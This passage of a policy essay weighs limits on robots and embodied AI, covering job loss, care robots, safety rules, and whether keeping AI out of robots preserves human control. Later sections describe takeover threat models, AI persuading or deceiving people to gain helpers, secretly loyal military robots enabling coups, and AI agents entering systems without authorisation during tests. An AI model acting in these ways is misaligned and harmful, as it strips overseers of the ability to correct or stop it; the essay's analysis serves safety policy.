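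The evidence that robots are spreading quickly is weak. Market Business News reports that companies installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, which is steady growth. Few humanoids are in use yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's analysis, reports that Agility Robotics earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that time. Roughly 2,000 humanoids from 2025 went into real-world use. If that number tripled every year for five years, it would reach about 486,000, still fewer than the industrial robots installed in 2025 alone.

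Workers in a single town could still lose their jobs quickly, which is a reason to provide advance notice, retraining and wage insurance. Capping a robot's speed to protect jobs would disguise an economic decision as a safety rule, and safety engineers have no special competence to make economic decisions.

### Are the rules arriving too late?

Perlo and colleagues compared the rules for classical robots, driverless cars and software agents in the United States, the EU and Britain. They found that the rules covered physical and informational risks best, and that hardly any addressed lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power or attachment for any of the three technologies.

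Even the coverage of physical risk had gaps. Unlike a driverless car, which stays on roads, a robot might enter homes, shops and schools. No certification process suited such a robot, and it wasn't clear which regulator would run one. A proposed American programme, AV STEP, would require manufacturers to disclose how they develop and operate automated vehicles, but it wouldn't cover other robots. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in important automated decisions, but that does little to stop a robot from walking into someone. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires companies to keep safety data for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues also call these requirements contradictory, but a company that keeps the data for a year would satisfy both.

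They recommend more safety research, compulsory certification before deployment, industry standards that include "black box" recorders, clearer liability, and plans for workers who lose their jobs. They acknowledge that the recorders would conflict with privacy. Some gaps have narrowed since 2025, particularly on liability, but *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) still found few comprehensive frameworks for humanoids or service robots. It also calls for standardised accident reports, which would be an easy first step, because regulators need to know how often robots hurt people before they can set sensible limits.

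Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, argues that the delay itself is the main danger. He doesn't claim that slow rules always do more harm than lost jobs. His point is that delay makes every other harm worse, because governments notice it late and respond after it has become hard to reverse. He distinguishes three delays:

- Observational lag is the time before a government can see where robots work and which tasks they have taken over. Employment statistics may show no change if a warehouse worker keeps the job but loses half the tasks.
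- Institutional lag is the time between a confirmed problem and a response such as a binding rule or a formal review.
- Distributive lag is the time before help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

Liu proposes that large users of robots report on deployment and its effects on work, that each company in the supply chain be responsible for what it controls, and that funds pay affected workers automatically. Reviews would start when the data cross a set threshold. In his warehouse example, this happens if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. He offers these numbers only as an illustration, but such a trigger is hard to design. With these thresholds, for instance, a warehouse could increase robot hours by 19% a year and double them in four years without starting a review.

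Liu is right that governments have poor data, and the reporting duty is useful even if robots spread slowly. His larger claim is less certain. He concedes that there is little direct evidence on the spread of robots with general-purpose models, and with a few thousand humanoids at work, rules haven't yet fallen far behind their use. Regulators who act early may also write rules for a kind of robot that nobody ends up building.

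### What do limits cost?

The most serious harm from limiting robots may be that some people go without care. Panorama's Italian article *Bambole, umanoidi e badanti artificiali* reports that Italy has about 438,000 registered home carers and will need at least 200,000 more by 2040 to maintain today's level of care. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes an American couple, Brenda and Brian Marquis, who couldn't find enough home help. A wheeled research robot now reminds Brian, who has dementia, to eat and drink, and guides him through exercises.

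But the main reason robots don't do the heavier care work is their limited physical ability, not the rules. Smiley points out in *Why AI Robots Won't Solve Our Elder Care Crisis* that most robots advertised for $20,000 to $30,000 can lift only about 20 kilograms, so they can't steady a falling adult or help someone off a toilet. NEO's claimed strength is greater, but lifting a weight is much easier than catching a person. Abolishing every rule today would provide very little of the care people now lack. If robots become capable of this work and the rules stay the same, the rules will prevent more care.

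People also continue to do dangerous work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 5,283 deaths from injuries at work in 2023, over a third of them in transport incidents. Once a machine is safer than people, delaying its use leads to injuries it could have prevented. At the crash rates reported for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers, Waymo's cars avoid about 155 injury crashes every three months.

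Rules can also favor established companies. If certification costs €1 million, a company that sells 10,000 robots pays €100 per robot, and one that sells 100 pays €10,000. Liu suggests scaling compliance costs to the size of the deployment. That makes sense for fees and paperwork but not for protection against falls, because a start-up's robot is just as heavy and can injure someone just as badly.

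Strict countries may also lose production to laxer ones, though a safety rule for robots sold in Europe applies wherever they are made, which limits the risk. Companies can move testing more easily, and the experience gained from it moves too. Kwak and Lee (2026) report in *노인 부축 로봇 넘어지면?*, a South Korean newspaper article, that Korean privacy rules restrict filming in public and that hiding faces may make training less accurate. In China, the maker of the SeeLight S1 plans to place robots in Wuhan homes free of charge in 2027. However, China is also preparing its own mandatory safety standards.

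### A humanoid in a frail person's home

A precautionary rule forbids a use until the manufacturer shows it is safe. A proportionate rule matches the restriction to the size of the risk and takes the benefits into account. Perlo and colleagues favour something close to a proportionate rule, with stricter tests for an autonomous limousine than for a toy.

Suppose that a frail woman of 85 lives alone, and an aide visits for two hours a day. Her family wants to buy her a 60-kilogram humanoid. ABC News notes that humanoids endanger people with limited mobility if they trip and fall. The two rules might draw the line as follows:

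| Task | Precautionary rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reminding her to drink while the robot sits on its charger | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fetching a glass while she sits | Forbidden until falls are proven rare | Allowed if the robot keeps its distance and puts the glass on a table |
| Carrying hot soup | Forbidden | Allowed while the aide is there |
| Steadying her as she walks | Forbidden | Only in supervised trials |

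They also require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose she has a 30% chance of a serious fall each year, and a robot that fetches things would reduce this to 20%. If an injury from the robot would be about as bad, she benefits as long as its chance of falling on her is below 10% a year. By the rule of three, 30 robot-years without such an accident would be enough evidence of this, and 100 homes could collect them in under four months. A precautionary regulator who required a rate below one in 10,000 a year would need 30,000 robot-years without an accident, which would take 1,000 homes 30 years.

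Neither rule gives a satisfactory answer. The precautionary rule prevents most of the experience that could satisfy it, and she may fall in the meantime. But a robot with nearly a 10% yearly chance of falling on its owner is a terrible product, even if she is slightly better off with it than with nothing. The proportionate rule fails here because it was applied only to a choice between the humanoid and no robot. A light robot on a wide wheeled base could also fetch the glass, with far less danger of toppling onto her.

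Limiting robots as a precaution is easiest to justify when a safer machine can do the same job, and when the person at risk can't step aside or reach the stop button. It is hardest to justify when there is no safer alternative and waiting also leads to injuries.

### Body, model, task or place?

Limits on a robot's body are the easiest to check. An inspector can weigh a robot and cut its power to see whether it falls, and a software update can't change its weight. This makes such limits well suited to preventing irreversible injury, but a weight limit restricts a robot that folds towels in an empty room as much as one that helps someone walk.

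Limits on the AI model, such as a rule that every new version must run on a few robots first, suit faults that spread through software. They are poorly suited to preventing injuries, because the same model could be harmless in a smart speaker and dangerous in a 60-kilogram body. The argument for restricting models because of catastrophic risk is separate.

Limits on tasks match the danger most closely and make the best use of test results, but they depend on the robot recognising what it is doing. Limits on places are simpler, because the robot only has to detect its location, and they also protect privacy in the bedroom or bathroom. They fail when different people are present, such as when a grandchild visits.

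For the woman in the example, the first safeguard should be a light, stable robot body, which removes most of the danger of a fall before anyone has to trust the software. Limits on the robot's tasks can then address remaining dangers, such as hot soup, and her family can relax those limits as evidence of safety accumulates. Rooms she wants to keep private can be off limits from the start. Insurance and help for displaced care workers fall outside these four kinds of limit and would be just as necessary if the robot never hurt anyone.

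## Would keeping AI out of robots prevent a loss of human control?

People lose control of AI systems when they can no longer correct or stop them. The argument for limiting robots to prevent this is different from the argument for preventing accidents, such as a robot spilling hot soup. AI systems without bodies depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs, so people might keep some control over AI by not giving it bodies. This is partly right, but software can do great harm without robots, and a ban on AI in all robots would be very hard to enforce.

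The argument has four steps:

1. An AI system acting against people would need physical means. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied how AI might cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, they concluded that it would need control of important physical systems, as well as the intention, the ability to deceive or persuade people, and the ability to survive without human maintainers.
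2. Today people supply those means. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra starts from this dependence in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* She defines self-sufficient AI as AI with its own factories, mines, chip plants and robots, which could keep growing if every human died.
3. Capable robots would end the dependence. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers this plausible within five to ten years.
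4. Limiting robots therefore preserves a check on AI.

Someone can accept the first three steps but reject the fourth. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, believes an AI's extinction plan would fail if any of the four conditions were missing. But he doesn't want to stop AI development entirely, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, and in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he calls pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns.

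### Can software act without robots?

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity even without robot bodies. He thinks they could persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people into helping, and operate machines by remote control. He leaves open whether they would ever want to act against people. In his earlier book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that would be far better than any human at hacking, manipulating people, making money and inventing weapons.

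Karnofsky thinks that AI no cleverer than people would also be dangerous, because there could be so many copies of it. He assumes that training the first such system takes $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ per second. The computers used for training could then supply

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of work, or 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are rough guesses about a system that didn't exist, but the result could be ten times too high and still leave 30 million workers.

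He compares the danger to a huge number of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that software is harmless because it has no body. But later in his scenarios, AI systems eventually build factories, robots and military equipment or take over other people's. He also mentions biological weapons, which would require fewer machines. A limit on robots could therefore block some routes to lasting AI control without preventing the earlier steps.

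By 2026 there was evidence about those earlier steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had entered real organisations' computer systems without authorisation during security tests. The agents needed no robots to do this. The incidents show that software agents can cause harm in systems nobody assigned them to work on, but not that the agents could have kept control of anything. People still ran the computers the agents depended on, and both companies afterwards paused some of their training or testing.

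### How well can AI persuade people?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people argue for British policy positions in text chats, typically for 14 minutes. The people they were trying to persuade rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, without being told whether they were talking to an AI. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

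Forty-three of these debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The difference disappeared only when the researchers slowed the AI to human speed, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed down, so its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

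Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could get people to act. Compared with a control group, people gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI, and 6.6 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers.

Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake.

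A short-lived effect is enough when someone only has to act once, for example to make a payment. Keeping a power plant running takes the cooperation of many people for years, and a change of opinion that mostly fades within ten months is weak evidence that AI could secure it. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this. Wages might work where persuasion fails, since most power plant workers don't need to share the owner's opinions.

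Recruiting helpers also risks discovery. As an invented example, if one person in 10,000 agrees to help an AI system and one in 1,000 reports the approach, an AI that contacts a million people gains 100 helpers but prompts 1,000 reports. An AI that can persuade many people might therefore still be unable to do so in secret.

### Does dependence give people control?

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed human maintainers would soon stop working, so an AI with a goal of staying in operation would have a reason to keep people alive. This is the strongest part of the argument from physical dependence, but it only addresses extinction, and people could lose control of AI even if they all survived.

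Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies to RAND that once people had lost control, an AI could rely on them for physical work at first and build robots later. A ban on robots wouldn't help by then, because the people meant to enforce it would no longer have the power to. The reply assumes that people couldn't regain control in the meantime, but an AI that needs human electricians is easier to switch off than one that doesn't.

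An AI system's dependence on human workers may not be enough to keep it under human control. Dictators depend on farmers, engineers and soldiers and still rule them. Workers can use that dependence as leverage only if enough of them know what is happening, agree on what to do, and can stop work without being replaced or punished. Hyundai's employees met these conditions in 2026, when their strikes halted car production. People who work for an AI system without knowing it would not meet the first condition.

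### How soon could machines do without people?

Human workers lose this power if robots can do all essential physical work, including building more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how this might happen in three stages:

- AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.
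- Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With existing physical technology, such a system could copy itself about once a year.
- Microscopic machines build products atom by atom and might copy themselves within days or weeks.

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the same stages and the natural resources that could limit growth.

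While AI only directs human workers, people can still refuse to work. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* describes unskilled workers whom AI coaches through construction tasks by phone. This arrangement needs no robots, so a ban on AI in robots wouldn't prevent it. People lose the power to refuse when robots take over the work. Kokotajlo, a well-known AI forecaster, expects that AI would then by default take over and wipe out humanity, because it could pursue its goals better without people. Atom-by-atom manufacturing is the most speculative stage. Living cells show that tiny machines can copy themselves, but nobody has built one that can make whatever its owner wants.

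Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, supports the estimate of one year with American statistics on what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In its standard form, this kind of calculation looks for the fastest growth rate $g$ at which an economy can supply all its own needs:

$$x = Ax + gBx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of each industry, $A$ the goods that production uses up, and $B$ the machines and buildings it requires. If an economy has one industry, and a dollar of yearly output uses up 40 cents of goods and requires a dollar's worth of machines, then $1 = 0.4 + g$, so output grows by 60% a year and doubles in about 18 months. A real economy can't grow like this today because there wouldn't be enough workers to operate the new machines. If robots do that work, factories can make more of them as output grows.

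Binder finds that a fully automated economy would double about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half. Growth would be slower at first, with electricity generation, for example, taking about four years to double for the first time. These estimates assume AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and he concedes that current systems aren't close.

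He also assumes good robots. A $30,000 robot that replaces a worker costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Today's faster robots take three times as long as a person, so at that price they would need 18 weeks, plus time for charging and repairs. But slower or more expensive robots would matter little to his estimate, because he finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate. His assumption that robots will be able to do every essential task is more doubtful. Humanoid production is growing fast, but very few of the robots do useful work, and those in Figure's home trials failed at household chores nearly half the time.

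AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* expects AI to transform manufacturing, but it criticises the picture of crowds of robots building more robots. It calls the idea of humanoids simply replacing factory workers cartoonish. If specialised machines do most of the work instead, a ban on humanoids alone would not cover them.

Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a good answer about growth but not about control, because a factory in which people do one essential task in 20 still stops if they refuse to do it, at least once its stocks run out. People could therefore keep their check on AI through a very large industrial boom and lose it only when machines took over the last essential tasks. Binder expects that to happen by the time the economy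 has grown 20-fold.

### What happens when robots replace soldiers?

Robots could also help a few people take control from everyone else, even if AI has no aims of its own. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that someone who wants to seize power illegally normally needs soldiers and police to cooperate, and some may refuse. Machines built to be loyal to one leader would remove this obstacle. The paper also warns of military robots that pass every security test but are secretly loyal to the people who built them.

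Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives a recent example of human refusal. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something much worse. Suppose that a coup needs the cooperation of $n$ commanders and each refuses with probability $r$. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is

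$$P = (1-r)^n$$

With 20 commanders and a 10% chance that each refuses, $P$ is only about 12%. If robots allow one commander to do the work of all 20, $P$ rises to 90%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. One refusal may encourage others, or fear may stop anyone from refusing.

Human refusal is also an imperfect protection. War on the Rocks describes the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, in which American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 people, mostly old men, women and children. An American helicopter crew landed several times to help the villagers and confronted the officer in charge. Identical robots would probably not have split this way, and would either all have joined the massacre or all have tried to stop it.

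Binder extends the argument beyond coups. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence. He notes that rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people, and that full automation could let every government do the same. This would take much longer than a coup and might not break any law.

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI developers check their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Forethought adds rules for the use of force:

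- Limit how much autonomous force any one person can command.
- Require several people to approve its use.
- Make weapons work only in certain areas.
- Record how the government uses AI, so that others can investigate abuses.
- Train government AI to follow the law, even when someone orders it not to.

The first two rules restore a check that robots remove, because they require a leader to get several people to agree. But they work only if those people are independent, and a leader who can dismiss anyone who objects will soon be left with only people who approve. The rule on operating areas could stop a weapon made for defending the border from operating in the capital.

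Training robots to refuse unlawful orders is more controversial. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* points out that governments promise to keep military AI under human control, and a robot that may disobey seems to break that promise. If a robot refuses to attack, a person can still carry out the mission, so a refusal is easier to correct than an unlawful attack. But the robot also has to judge what is lawful, which lawyers dispute even when they have plenty of time. Forethought accepts that it is still unclear which laws the AI should follow and how it should recognise a violation.

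### Could anyone enforce a general ban?

A ban on AI in robots would first have to define a robot. Driverless cars, drones and factory machines already sense and act in the physical world with little help. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used its robots to make more robots for decades. Banning AI in all these machines would shut down services people use every day, but exempting them would still let AI have bodies that aren't human-shaped.

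The ban would also have to stop people from connecting AI to machines they already own. Anthropic's Project Fetch and the tests of GPT-6 Astra used robots that anyone can buy. Nobody can tell by looking at a robot arm which model will later control it. Companies would probably obey a ban, but it would be much harder to enforce against hobbyists, criminals and foreign armies.

Competition makes enforcement even harder. Binder argues that if one American state banned robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China would gain a far larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the United States and China would have to bind every other country. If output doubled every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, including weapons. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world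 combined, and whether authoritarian states might win that race even if they developed advanced AI more slowly.

The same pressure played a part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the Pentagon believed it needed the most capable AI without guardrails to stay ahead of competitors.

These are strong reasons to doubt a ban on every robot, but weaker reasons to doubt a limit on scale. A workshop with ten robots is easy to miss, but satellites can photograph the mines, power plants and factories that a country has to build to double its industry every year. Rivals would still have to react quickly, because at that rate output grows by about 41% in six months. The future that *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* presents as good depends on international coordination, and Kokotajlo gives humanity only a 25–30% chance of achieving it.

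### Which narrower limits would help?

A limit aimed at one way of losing control could cost much less than a general ban.

| What people would limit | What it would preserve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI in all robots | The need for people in most physical work | Very high cost and little chance of enforcement |
| Military and police robots | The need for many people to agree before a government uses force | Secrecy and fear of rivals |
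| Robots that build robots | The need for people in making and repairing machines | Ordinary factory machines already make robot parts |
| Large unsupervised fleets | The ability to stop many robots at once | Companies can divide a fleet on paper |

The general ban would do the most to keep human labour necessary, but it would also rule out driverless cars that already prevent injuries and any robot that could care for people at home. It would restrict many machines that have nothing to do with control. A single robot that carries coffee in a kitchen, for example, does almost nothing to make AI independent of people. The ban also would not have prevented the computer intrusions of 2026.

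The case for limits is strongest for military and police robots. A human leader could misuse obedient machines well before any AI became self-sufficient or turned against people, so the case doesn't depend on a forecast that either will happen. Debates about weapons law mostly concern whether a person approves each attack. To prevent a coup, the law would also have to specify how many people must approve and whether they can all answer to the same leader. Forethought admits that such rules might slow down a democracy's armed forces, so it favours rules that weaken them little. Requiring several people to approve the use of robots against a country's own population fits that aim fairly well, since it wouldn't delay, for example, a ship's defence against missiles.

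A limit on robots that build robots most closely fits the argument from physical dependence. A total ban would be hard to define, because the same machine can cut gears for cars and humanoid robots, and its owner may not care which. Governments could instead require that people keep some essential jobs, such as restarting power plants or maintaining the machines that make chips. This would cost little today because robots can't do those jobs anyway. Once they could, the rule would begin to matter, but it would also become expensive. The workers would need the authority and the practical means to stop production, since a person who only follows a computer's instructions provides no check.

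A limit on unsupervised fleets would address a nearer danger. If 100,000 household robots take instructions from one company's servers, an intruder or a faulty AI model could misdirect all of them at once. Regulators could require a person to be in charge of every large fleet and each robot to have a stop control that works without the company's network or the AI. They could also cap the number of robots one account can command. The person in charge couldn't watch every robot, but would only have to notice a fleet-wide problem and halt the robots. A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its robots among subsidiaries, so regulators would have to count all robots that share software and servers as one fleet.
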